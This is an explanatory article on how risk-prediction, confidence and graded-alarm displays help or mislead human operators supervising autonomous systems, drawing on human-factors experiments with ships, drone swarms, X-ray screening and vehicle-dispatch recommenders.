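# Risk-prediction displays for autonomous systems: showing operators confidence, time horizons and similar past states

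## What a risk prediction tells the person supervising an autonomous system

A risk prediction is an estimate of the probability that a specific bad outcome will occur within a stated time. Risk-prediction displays show these estimates to people who supervise autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that carry out a task without moment-to-moment control. Examples include a ship holding its place above an oil well, a drone on patrol, a self-driving car on a motorway and a software agent working through a list of jobs. The estimate can come from the system itself or from a separate monitor, and is meant to help the supervisor decide whether to step in before something goes wrong. Most research on these displays belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

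The supervisor of an autonomous system spends most of a shift watching it work. On autonomous ships, Christensen (2025) explains, an operator in a control centre on land monitors the vessel and intervenes when needed, because automation that performs well in ordinary conditions can still fail when a sensor breaks, when someone jams the satellite positioning signal, or when a situation is ambiguous or rare. Most of these centres give each operator one vessel. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the task for drivers of automated cars. Drivers who use lane centring together with adaptive cruise control must watch the road the whole time. If the car can handle traffic jams by itself, the driver may do other things but has to take over on request, and by then may know little about the surrounding traffic.

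The supervisor has to decide, repeatedly, whether to override the system, and a good overall record does not settle that decision. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, give the example of a system that was right in 99% of its tests. The supervisor cannot tell from that figure whether the present case is one of the 1% the system gets wrong, or whether present conditions resemble the tests at all. A risk prediction is useful because it applies to the ship being supervised, over the next few minutes.

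### One message, piece by piece

Consider an invented message. It appears on the screen of an operator who supervises a ship's dynamic positioning system, the autopilot that runs the thrusters to hold a vessel over one spot. (The job is real, and van Diggelen, van den Broek and colleagues (2018), in *An Intelligent Operator Support System for Dynamic Positioning*, proposed an assistant for it.)

> High risk of losing position within 10 minutes. Confidence 80%. 40 similar past states, 12 of which ended badly.

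From the prediction "losing position", the operator knows which bad outcome to expect and so which instruments to check, but not the cause. In Trust Radio's *Only Those Who Can Interrogate Automation Will Thrive*, Captain Precious Atteh distinguishes a drive-off, in which the system pushes the ship the wrong way, from a drift-off, in which the ship loses thrust. After an alarm, Atteh advises spending three seconds checking that the ship is really moving and that no sensor has failed, three more checking thrusters and power, and the next few taking manual control if the ship is still heading for danger.

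"Within 10 minutes" is the time horizon, the period ahead that the prediction covers. That is much longer than Atteh's ten seconds, and could give the operator time to warn the subsea crew, prepare to disconnect from the well or call a colleague to the bridge. But the event could happen at any point in that period, so the lead time, which runs from the warning to the event, could be nine minutes or thirty seconds. A probability is also hard to interpret without its horizon, since any ship is more likely to lose position over a day than over ten minutes.

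The last part of the message is a count of similar states, which are recorded past situations that a chosen distance measure places close to the present one, perhaps because wind, current and thruster load were nearly the same. Of the 40 similar states, 12 ended in a loss of position, so the negative-outcome rate is 12/40, or 30%. An operator who can open the records can check how well those states match the present one. If all 40 come from steady weather and a squall is now coming in, the 30% rate is a poor guide to tonight's risk.

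"High" is the vaguest word in the message. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for written analysis, assigns the word "unlikely" to probabilities between 20% and 45%, and a 30% chance of losing position falls in that range. The same 30% can still fairly be called "high risk" if it is far above the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs regardless of any warning. If this ship loses position in one ten-minute period in a thousand, 30% is 300 times the usual risk. The label can also be fair because of what a loss would cost. Suppose breaking off the job costs $50,000 and reliably prevents a loss of position that would cost $1 million. Breaking off is then worthwhile at any risk above 5%. The operator needs a numerical probability to make that calculation.

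### Risk, confidence and estimate uncertainty

Confidence is the system's stated chance that its own prediction or advice is correct. Here, "Confidence 80%" means the system states an 80% chance that its prediction of high risk is correct. A hurried reader will probably mistake this for the chance of losing position, which is 30% according to the count in the same message.

The numbers fit together if the designers define "high" as, for example, any risk above 25%. Twelve of the 40 cases ended badly, so the estimated risk is 30%. Forty cases are a modest sample, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, and that range is the estimate uncertainty. If every level of risk seemed equally plausible beforehand, these results leave a 79% chance that the true risk exceeds 25%. The display could round this to "80%", which is the confidence that "high" is the right label.

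If the system had ten times the data in the same proportions, with 120 bad outcomes in 400 similar states, the risk would still be 30%, but the range would shrink to roughly 26% to 35% and the confidence would rise to about 99%. A change on the screen from "confidence 80%" to "confidence 99%" looks alarming, even though the ship is in no more danger. The risk helps the operator decide whether to stop the job, while a wide range is a reason to look for more information if there is time. If there isn't, a 30% risk justifies the same action whether the range is wide or narrow.

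Specialists also confuse these quantities. Cancro and colleagues put confidence and risk into a single category in their classification. They also found two earlier papers that seemed to agree that "confidence" affects people's trust, but the word referred to the system's past performance in one and to how closely the current case matched the training data in the other. Among the members of the public interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some took a chatbot's confidence to be the probability of a correct answer, some took it to be agreement among sources, and others thought the AI had already checked its answer.

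American intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem for decades. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence here refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so it is closer to estimate uncertainty than to a chance of being right. According to NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and since released, the rule exists because senior readers could not tell what the two terms meant when they appeared together. The paper gives an invented example of a nonsensical pairing, a forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, held with low confidence. Separating the terms did not end the confusion, because agencies continued to define confidence differently. The ship's message would comply with the ODNI rule because it puts them in separate sentences, but it would still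 need a line explaining what the 80% refers to.

Even designers may not know whether a model's confidence score matches its real-world success rate. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, can produce its score by counting the share of trees that vote for an answer, while a neural network usually derives one from its output layer. These scores come from the model's internal calculations, so someone has to check them against actual outcomes.

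### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a display's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a display gives 100 warnings, each stating a 30% risk of losing position within ten minutes, about 30 should come true. If only 10 do, the display overstates the risk threefold, and if 60 do, it states half the true risk. Even when a display is well calibrated, chance will usually put the count somewhere between 21 and 39.

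Confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence prove correct. This is easy to check for yes-or-no predictions but harder for a label like "high risk", because the outcome of a single ten-minute period doesn't show whether the risk was above 25%. On a working ship, an operator who heeds warnings prevents some of the losses, so a well-calibrated display will seem to overstate the risk when compared with the log. A fair check needs simulations, or past runs in which nobody intervened.

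Besides being calibrated, a useful display must give higher probabilities before a loss of position than before an uneventful period. If the ship loses position in one ten-minute period in a thousand, a display that always reads "0.1%" is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use it to tell when the risk is higher.

### Ignoring good warnings and following bad ones

At a true risk of 30%, about seven in ten warnings will be followed by no failure. Stopping the job for all ten is still a good decision, given the consequences described above. A warning is bad if it states the wrong risk, such as 30% when the true risk is 1%, and one uneventful evening is not enough to show that.

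In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two failures in how people use automation, disuse and misuse. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced it commonly to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Misuse is relying on automation too heavily. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, and misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

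The *Royal Majesty*'s crew trusted a system that seemed to be working, which is different from obeying an alarm. Researchers call acting on a system's warnings compliance and trusting its silence reliance. The distinction matters for display design because different faults reduce each one. In the studies that *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviewed, false alarms reduced compliance, while missed events led people to monitor more and so reduced reliance. But drivers in one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low.

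Automation bias means following automated advice without enough checking, even when the advice is wrong. Cancro and colleagues cite the operators of a Patriot missile battery who trusted its targeting system and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. Drnec and colleagues attribute the bias partly to a preference for the least mental effort, and report that it grows with workload and with the stakes. A supervisor who has other work to do is therefore more prone to the bias, and is also the person who most needs a warning.

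Raising operators' trust would reduce disuse but worsen misuse, and lowering it would do the reverse. Most of this literature therefore aims for trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do. Calibration here describes the person's trust, not the accuracy of the system's forecasts. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. They call it overtrust when the attitude exceeds the system's abilities and distrust when it falls short. They also ask for resolution, meaning that trust should change noticeably when capability does. An operator who trusts the positioning system "about 90%" in all weathers may have the right level of trust on average but the wrong level in every storm. Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still try to maximize trust, whatever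 the technology.

### Preference, trust and decisions

Asking operators which display works best is not a reliable test, because their reported trust can stay the same while their behaviour changes. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, see an automated aid's answer, and then keep or change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid went from 50% to 100% reliable for half the participants and from 100% to 50% for the rest. Rated trust stayed flat in both groups, but the trends in how often people switched to the aid's answer ran in opposite directions, following its reliability. The effect was modest, since the difference between the groups was statistically clear but neither group's trend was clear by itself, and an online colour task is very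 different from work on a ship's bridge.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested displays in two studies, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they saw an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident in their answers. In the second study, with 100 people, those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option gave their display the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. They scored 60.5%, which was not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer. They would have scored about the same by copying the AI every time, since it was right on 60% of the puzzles.

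In a third study, on verbal logic problems, however, the AI's written explanations earned the best ratings and also produced the best accuracy, 72.5% against 48.5% for the answer alone. So the display with the best ratings is sometimes the better one, but nobody can know in advance when it will be.

Stated preference has its own weakness in that people misjudge what drives it. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. Operators choosing among risk displays may judge their own reasons more accurately, but that needs testing too.

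An operator's decisions need more than one score because a display can improve correct acceptance (following right advice) at the expense of correct rejection (refusing wrong advice), or the reverse. On the visual puzzles, people who read the AI's explanations chose its answer in 84.2% of the cases where it was right, but found the correct answer in only 16.2% of the cases where it was wrong. For people shown probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. Cohen and colleagues could not rule out chance as the source of these differences, but a supervisor would care a great deal which pattern a display encouraged, and a single accuracy figure would not show it.

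Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people used AI advice appropriately. (By "reliance" they mean accepting advice of any kind.) In 20 of them, participants first answered without help, so the researchers could distinguish people who changed their minds because of the advice from people who already agreed with it. Researchers can do the same with a ship's operator by pausing a simulator before the warning appears and asking for the operator's own judgment. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, who have little basis for telling when the machine is wrong.

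## Which probability to show: an experiment with a drone threat detector

A display designer can calculate several accurate probabilities from a warning system's test record and has to choose which one to show. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three choices, using a simulated threat detector for a swarm of drones. The detector judged 50 sets of photographs. It raised an alarm for 13 of the 15 sets that contained a threat and missed the other 2. It raised a false alarm for 11 of the 35 sets without a threat and stayed silent for the other 24.

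Those counts give five percentages:

- The overall success likelihood is 74%, because 37 of the 50 judgments were right.
- The hit rate is 87%, because the detector caught 13 of the 15 threats.
- The specificity is 69%, because it stayed silent for 24 of the 35 harmless sets.
- The positive predictive value is 54%, because 13 of its 24 alarms were real.
- The negative predictive value is 92%, because 24 of its 26 silences were right.

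(Du and colleagues call specificity the "correct rejection rate". The medical term avoids confusion with a person's correct rejection of wrong advice.)

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether such figures help operators, and Du and colleagues suspected that this was because the experiments had disclosed different figures. In their review, people who were told the predictive values or the overall success likelihood usually benefited, while people in one study who were told only the hit rate showed no sign of benefiting.

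### From the hit rate to the predictive value

An operator who has just heard an alarm needs to know the chance that it is real. This is the positive predictive value, P(threat | alarm), where the bar means "given". The hit rate, P(alarm | threat), is the chance of an alarm when a threat is present.

Bayes' rule converts one into the other. There are two ways to calculate the chance that a threat is present and the alarm sounds: multiply the base rate of threats by the hit rate, or multiply the overall chance of an alarm by the positive predictive value. Both give the same answer, so:

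> P(threat | alarm) × P(alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat)

Dividing both sides by P(alarm) isolates the predictive value. Since every alarm comes from either a real threat or a harmless case, P(alarm) is the sum of two parts:

> P(threat | alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) ÷ [P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) + P(alarm | no threat) × P(no threat)]

Du and colleagues give the example of an airport security officer whose detector sounds for 95% of bags that contain a threat and for 5% of bags that don't. One bag in a hundred contains a threat. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 16%.

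Among 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and 95 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,900 are harmless, but 5% of them, or 495, set it off too, so only 95 of the 590 alarms are real. The alarm is still informative, because the probability that a bag contains a threat rises from 1% to 16% after an alarm and falls to about 0.05% without one.

The same detector would have a positive predictive value of 89% if three bags in ten contained a threat, but only 2% if one in a thousand did. The invented example of a ship losing position used a base rate of one in a thousand, and other events that supervisors watch for, such as aborted landings at airports, are also rare.

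People often leave the base rate out of such judgments, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Du and colleagues give two further reasons why operators struggle with hit rates. Operators may not know the base rate, or they may confuse the hit rate with the chance that an alarm signals a real threat, since both sound like a measure of accuracy. An officer who confuses the two believes a bag that sets off the alarm is 95% likely to hold a threat, when the chance is 16%. The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a detector that sounded for every bag would have a hit rate of 100% even though its alarms would give the officer no information.

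Designers might still quote hit rates because they are easier to obtain. A laboratory can measure a detector's hit rate and specificity with any mix of threats and harmless cases, but a predictive value holds only for a particular base rate. If a designer measures the predictive value in tests where 30% of cases are threats and shows it on a device used where 1% are, the display will greatly overstate the risk.

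### Steering the swarm and checking the photographs

Du and colleagues analysed results from 60 university students, who did two tasks at once in ten-second trials. Each trial began with a steering task, in which they used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a crosshair. A second display showed four photographs from the drones, one of which might contain a threat (a person). Participants could see only one display at a time, and switching between them took half a second.

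When the detector found a threat, a red alert appeared on the steering display and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Participants could then report a threat immediately, do nothing, or switch displays and check the photographs themselves. When the detector was silent, they could keep steering or check the photographs anyway.

Steering earned up to 10 points per trial and detection up to 5. A correct report earned 5 points minus half a point for each second it took, correctly reporting nothing earned the full 5, and a wrong decision earned none. The researchers chose these values after a pilot study in which people lost about 3.7 steering points per trial when they did both jobs. They wanted the likely gain from one job to match the likely loss on the other.

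Each participant completed 50 trials with the detector described above and 50 with a better one, which was right 90% of the time. One group saw the overall success likelihood, another the two predictive values, and another the hit rate and specificity. Before starting, participants had to correctly calculate their group's type of figure from an example, and the figure stayed on screen throughout. The researchers did not tell participants the base rate, which was 30%.

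The experiment used strict definitions of compliance and reliance. Compliance meant reporting a threat after an alarm without looking at the photographs, and reliance meant neither reporting nor looking when the detector was silent. Participants also rated their trust every five trials. In the table, the number before each slash is for the less reliable detector and the number after it is for the more reliable one.

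| Figures on screen | Trust (0–100) | Compliance | Reliance | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success: 74% / 90% | 53 / 77 | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Predictive values: 54% and 92% / 78% and 97% | 53 / 72 | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit rate and specificity: 87% and 69% / 93% and 89% | 59 / 70 | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The type of figure had no significant effect on trust or compliance, but it had a large effect on reliance. When the less reliable detector was silent, people who knew the predictive values did not check 84% of the time, while those who knew the hit rate and specificity did not check 38% of the time. The hit-rate group also had significantly lower total scores than both other groups, whose scores did not differ significantly.

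The hit-rate group lost its points on the steering task. All three groups detected threats about equally well, but people who kept checking the photographs when the detector was silent had less time to steer.

The participants may have misread the specificity, taking 69% to be the chance that a silence was right, when that chance was 92%. With both detectors, the groups' reliance follows the order of the figures that seemed to describe silence, which were 92%, 74% and 69% for the worse detector and 97%, 90% and 89% for the better one. Du and colleagues did not ask participants how they interpreted the numbers, so this is a guess. The compliance figures don't clearly show base-rate neglect, which would lead people to read an 87% hit rate as the chance that an alarm is real and obey alarms too readily.

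### How often should an operator check?

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the rate at which operators should ideally follow the detector. They reason that if the detector is right 92% of the time when it reports no threat, an operator should leave 92% of those reports unchecked. But the operator can't tell which 8% are wrong, and checking a random 8% would find very few of the missed threats. It makes more sense to ask whether a check is worth the effort.

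In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation from the same laboratory, Schuler (2024) proposes that an operator should follow alarms without checking when the positive predictive value is high, ignore them when it is low, and check in between. The boundaries depend on how much the operator loses by checking and by making a mistake. If every right decision gains the same amount that every wrong one loses, and checking loses half that amount, the operator should check when the positive predictive value is between 25% and 75%.

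The same reasoning applies to silences. In the drone experiment, checking a silence from the less reliable detector could save at most 5 points on 8% of occasions, or at most 0.4 points on average. Checking would probably lose more steering points than that, so the best policy was to check almost no silences. The predictive-value group came closest to this policy.

Every group in the experiment saw figures, so it could not show whether displaying predictive values is better than displaying no figures. Schuler tested this in a later experiment with 78 students, who did the same two jobs for 100 trials. This detector was right 67% of the time when it gave an alarm and 75% of the time when it stayed silent. Some participants saw the predictive values as percentages, some as frequencies (counts of right and wrong cases), and some saw no figures. Total scores did not differ significantly between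 the groups.

Participants with figures did seem to settle into a routine sooner. In the first 25 trials, people who saw frequencies left 48% of silences unchecked, compared with 28% for people who saw no figures, although the overall difference in reliance was not significant. Everyone got feedback after every trial, so people without figures could learn the detector's record from experience. A ship's operator who sees a loss of position once in several years can't learn that way, and might benefit more from a stated figure. The 67% figure also lies in the range where Schuler's rule can favour checking, so knowing it may not have helped people much in deciding whether to check.

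### Alarms with more than two levels

A predictive value is an average over all alarms of one kind, but some alarms rest on stronger evidence than others. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed replacing "alarm or no alarm" with several levels of likelihood. An ordinary detector sounds when its evidence passes a threshold. Adding a higher threshold separates weak evidence, which produces a "warning", from strong evidence, which produces an "alarm", and each level then has its own predictive value. (Confidence labels on individual pieces of advice, like those in experiments on dispatching uninhabited vehicles, take this further.)

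*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that Sorkin and colleagues found graded alerts helped people with the monitored task when their other task was difficult. Sorkin's study had only four participants.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) provides stronger support. Participants ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an automatic system checked containers for faults. With the two-level system, 43% of alarms were real. The three-level system raised just as many alerts but divided them into alarms (88% real) and warnings (29% real). Participants acted on about 70% of the two-level system's alarms, compared with 99% of the three-level system's alarms and 31% of its warnings. They also trusted the three-level system more and did better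 at both jobs when using it.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added a fourth level and tested 44 students. With more levels, the students made fewer wrong decisions, but only because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed just as many faulty containers, which is the more serious error in most safety work. The students with four levels acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only 1 of the 34 yellow ones. They treated yellow much like green, so an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

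Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested that possibility with 60 students in *Do we really need more stages?* (2020). They compared the three-level and four-level systems with two ordinary alarm systems, one with a low threshold and one with a higher threshold. The higher-threshold system's alarms were right 69% of the time. Raising the threshold made the detector miss more faults, but the people using it missed the fewest faults of any group and were the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones. They obeyed its alarms, whereas people with the low-threshold system ignored so many that the faults they missed this way outnumbered the extra faults their detector caught.

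However, this result comes from a task in which the alarm was the only evidence and 30% of containers were faulty. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would choose the higher threshold if they could be held responsible for missed events, and they suggest four levels as a compromise.

Graded alerts had no general benefit in Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. The ordinary alert gave the spoken warning "conflict conflict" or turned the display's border red. The graded version added "traffic traffic" or an amber border for borderline cases. In one experiment the graded alerts made tracking worse, and in the other they made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

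Wiczorek and Manzey object that these alerts indicated how close an aircraft would pass, not how likely a conflict was. The pilots could also see the traffic, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because in Wiczorek and Manzey's own study graded alarms still helped people who could inspect the raw data.

### X-ray screening at three levels of reliability

Whether extra levels help may also depend on how good the detector is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this with simulated baggage checks for a subway. Graduate students had nine seconds to decide whether an X-ray image contained a forbidden item such as a knife or gun, with advice from a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student worked at one reliability level and judged 100 images with each of three kinds of advice:

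- A binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe".
- A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.
- An automated decision hid the images that the system judged safe, leaving the student to check the rest.

Zhou compared the binary and graded alarms using d′, a standard measure of how well someone separates two kinds of case. It equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each is converted into a position on a bell curve, so guessing gives a score of zero.

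With the binary alarm, students did better as the system became more reliable, and at 90% reliability they beat the system working alone by about 11%. With the graded alarm, their average score rose between 70% and 80% reliability but dropped to 1.87 at 90%, below the system's own score of 2.56, which they could have matched by copying it.

The graded messages carried more information than the binary ones. In Zhou's planned message counts for the 90% system, a forbidden item was present in 89% of "Danger" images, 43% of "Warning" images, 22% of "Possible safe" images and 2% of "Safe" images. With the binary alarm, the figures were 79% for "Danger" and 5% for "Safe". Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and stress when students could have just followed a very reliable system.

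Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms or automated decisions for more reliable ones. The results support only part of this advice. The binary alarm was significantly better at 90% reliability, but the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. The support for graded alarms at low reliability comes mainly from interviews and trust ratings. Students using the 70% system said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down, and rated the graded alarm highest for competence and perceived reliability, though those differences were not significant.

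The study was also small, with usable data from 18 participants, six at each reliability level. Its published abstract reports a significant overall advantage for one alarm type, but the full paper's analysis finds none.

Forbidden items appeared in 30% of the images, which Zhou acknowledges is far more often than at a real checkpoint. By Bayes' rule, the 90% system's most confident "Danger" message would be right about 16% of the time instead of 89% if only 1% of bags held a forbidden item and the system's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

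## Confidence labels on advice for dispatching uninhabited vehicles

Software that recommends actions can label each recommendation with a confidence level, so the operator knows which advice to accept quickly and which to check. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested such labels with 131 students who dispatched simulated uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats and ground vehicles with nobody aboard).

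Each student completed 200 missions. In each one, two vehicles could reach a search area, and the student had up to 25 seconds to pick the better one. The vehicles differed in how soon they would arrive, how easily outsiders could detect them and how much fuel they would burn. The screen showed how much each quality counted. The choice was fairly easy when one quality carried 80% of the weight, but when two carried 45% each, the student had to compare the vehicles on both. Conditions such as rain changed a vehicle's scores only if they lay on its route.

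A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and the student accepted it or chose the other. The advice was right in 75% of missions. In the rest, the program had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both.

For 67 of the students, each recommendation carried the label "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", and each label appeared on half of the recommendations. The researchers explained that the labels meant a 60% and a 90% chance of the advice being right, and they arranged the missions so that both figures were exactly true. The other 64 students saw the same advice without labels. After every mission, all the students learned whether the advice had been right.

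The labels brought no overall gain. Students with labels accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, while students without them accepted 88% and rejected 73%. Students made roughly 85 good choices per 100 missions with labels and 84 without. Decision times and ratings of workload, trust and usability did not differ significantly either.

But the students did pay attention to the labels:

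| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Correct acceptance | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Correct rejection | 74% | 64% | 73% |
| d′ (ability to tell right advice from wrong) | 1.87 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| c (below zero means a leaning towards acceptance) | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.31 |

When the label was "highly confident", students accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload.

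### How a label changes acceptance without improving judgment

Signal detection theory explains this pattern by separating a person's ability to judge from their willingness to agree. Suppose a student studies the map and forms an impression of how good the recommended vehicle is. The impression is usually more favorable when the advice is right than when it is wrong, but the two ranges overlap. The student accepts the advice whenever the impression is more favorable than some threshold. If the threshold is lowered, the student accepts more right advice and more wrong advice without becoming better at judging vehicles.

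The measure d′, which Zhou used in the X-ray study, is the distance between the centres of the two ranges, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

> d′ = z(correct acceptance) − z(wrong acceptance)
>
> c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance) + z(wrong acceptance)]

Wrong acceptance is the share of wrong advice that the student accepts, or 100% minus correct rejection. Here z is the same bell-curve conversion as before, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

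With "somewhat confident" advice, the students accepted 87% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice. The z-scores of those rates are 1.13 and −0.64, which give a d′ of 1.77 and a c of −0.24. With "highly confident" advice, the rates were 91% and 36%. Their z-scores are 1.34 and −0.36, which give a d′ of 1.70 and a c of −0.49. The figures in the table differ slightly because the researchers calculated d′ and c for each person before averaging. The small difference in d′ was not statistically significant, but the shift in c was large and clear.

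The conversion also shows why correct acceptance can rise by four points while correct rejection falls by ten, even when ability has barely changed. The students were already accepting 87% of the right advice, so a lower threshold for acceptance could add only a little to that figure, but it could increase acceptance of wrong advice by much more.

### How much the labels could have helped

The best threshold depends on how likely the advice is to be right. An online supplement on signal detection, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives a formula for it that applies when both kinds of mistake cost the same. If p is the chance that the advice is right and ln is the natural logarithm, the best value of c is:

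> c* = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

For "somewhat confident" advice, the formula gives a threshold of about −0.22, almost exactly the one the students used. For "highly confident" advice, it gives about −1.22, but the students' threshold was only −0.53. If they aimed to make as many good choices as possible, they were too reluctant to accept this advice. Out of every 50 highly confident recommendations, 45 were right. The students rejected about four of those 45 and about three of the five wrong ones, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all 50.

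That is a poor rule when wrong advice is dangerous. If accepting wrong advice were even a third worse than rejecting right advice, the students would have done better by checking the advice, as they did, than by accepting it blindly. A student who used the formula's threshold would reject only about 37% of the wrong recommendations labeled "highly confident".

Even perfect use of the labels would have improved the students' choices only slightly. Someone with the students' average d′ who always used the best threshold would choose correctly in about 87.1% of missions without labels and 88.7% with them. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small difference, so the null result doesn't show that people can't use confidence information. In practice missions without the Recommender, the students were right about 83% of the time, so they were already more accurate than the advice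 was on average, and much more accurate than the "somewhat confident" advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out because the labels appeared equally often. A display that rarely showed "somewhat confident" might change operators' overall willingness to agree. The researchers also warn that the confidence itself can be wrong when the system has missed information or never had it. If advice that was right 60% of the time were mislabelled "highly confident", and operators reacted as these students did, they would accept about 14 wrong recommendations in every 100, compared with 10 under the correct label.

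### Showing the Recommender's reasoning

The same experiment also tested transparency, which had a clearer benefit. For 100 of the missions, students saw only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality. For the other 100, the display also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each quality and used bar graphs to show how the Recommender had calculated the scores. Each condition the Recommender considered appeared above a bar, so students could spot an error by noticing a missing symbol or a wrong number. Some of the missions with correct advice contained harmless errors, to discourage students from rejecting advice as soon as they found an error.

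With the fuller display, correct acceptance rose from 86% to 91% and d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also decided about a second faster, reported less workload, and rated trust and usability higher.

Students correctly rejected wrong advice 72% of the time with the simpler display and 73% with the fuller one, even though the fuller one showed the program's errors. The fuller display made students better judges of the advice but also more willing to agree with it, as c moved from −0.25 to −0.39. If their threshold for agreeing had not changed, the improvement in d′ would have raised correct rejection by about five percentage points. A supervisor whose main job is to catch the system's mistakes would get little help from this display.

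The researchers had expected the labels and the reasoning to work well together, because a "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to study the graphs more carefully. They found no sign of this. Low confidence increased students' inclination to disagree with the advice by about the same amount on either display.

### Pilots who benefited from updated confidence

Confidence information improved pilots' performance in a flight simulator. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first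 response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The confidence levels meant something very different for the icing aid. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that it was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence ones. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which was usually the right choice but meant disregarding the advice in the quarter of low-confidence trials where it was right.

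In the vehicle task, a student relying only on the label should have accepted the advice whether it was labelled 60% or 90%, so the label could only help in deciding how carefully to check the advice. The icing aid's confidence could change the decision by itself, because a pilot with no other information should have followed the aid when its confidence was high and rejected it when its confidence was low.

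When there are only two possible answers, an aid whose answer has a 25% chance of being right should give the opposite answer, which has a 75% chance. The pilots in the icing study may have gained partly by correcting advice that the designers could have corrected for them, so the result may overstate how much confidence displays help when an aid is well designed.

Other differences between the two experiments could also matter. The pilots were flying an aircraft, while the students had no other task and could check every recommendation against the map. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that confidence is more useful when other work leaves less time for checking. That would also fit the benefits of graded alarms for people doing two tasks at once. Each student also saw one fixed label per mission, whereas a pilot could see confidence fall after choosing a response and take that as a cue to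 try something else. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

### Graded advice about coloured dots

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) found no benefit from graded advice in three experiments with 113 people in total. Participants judged whether a speckled image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid gave its answer with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the other, it gave only the colour.

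The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with numbers and by 0.55 in the experiment without them. People were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed its advice.

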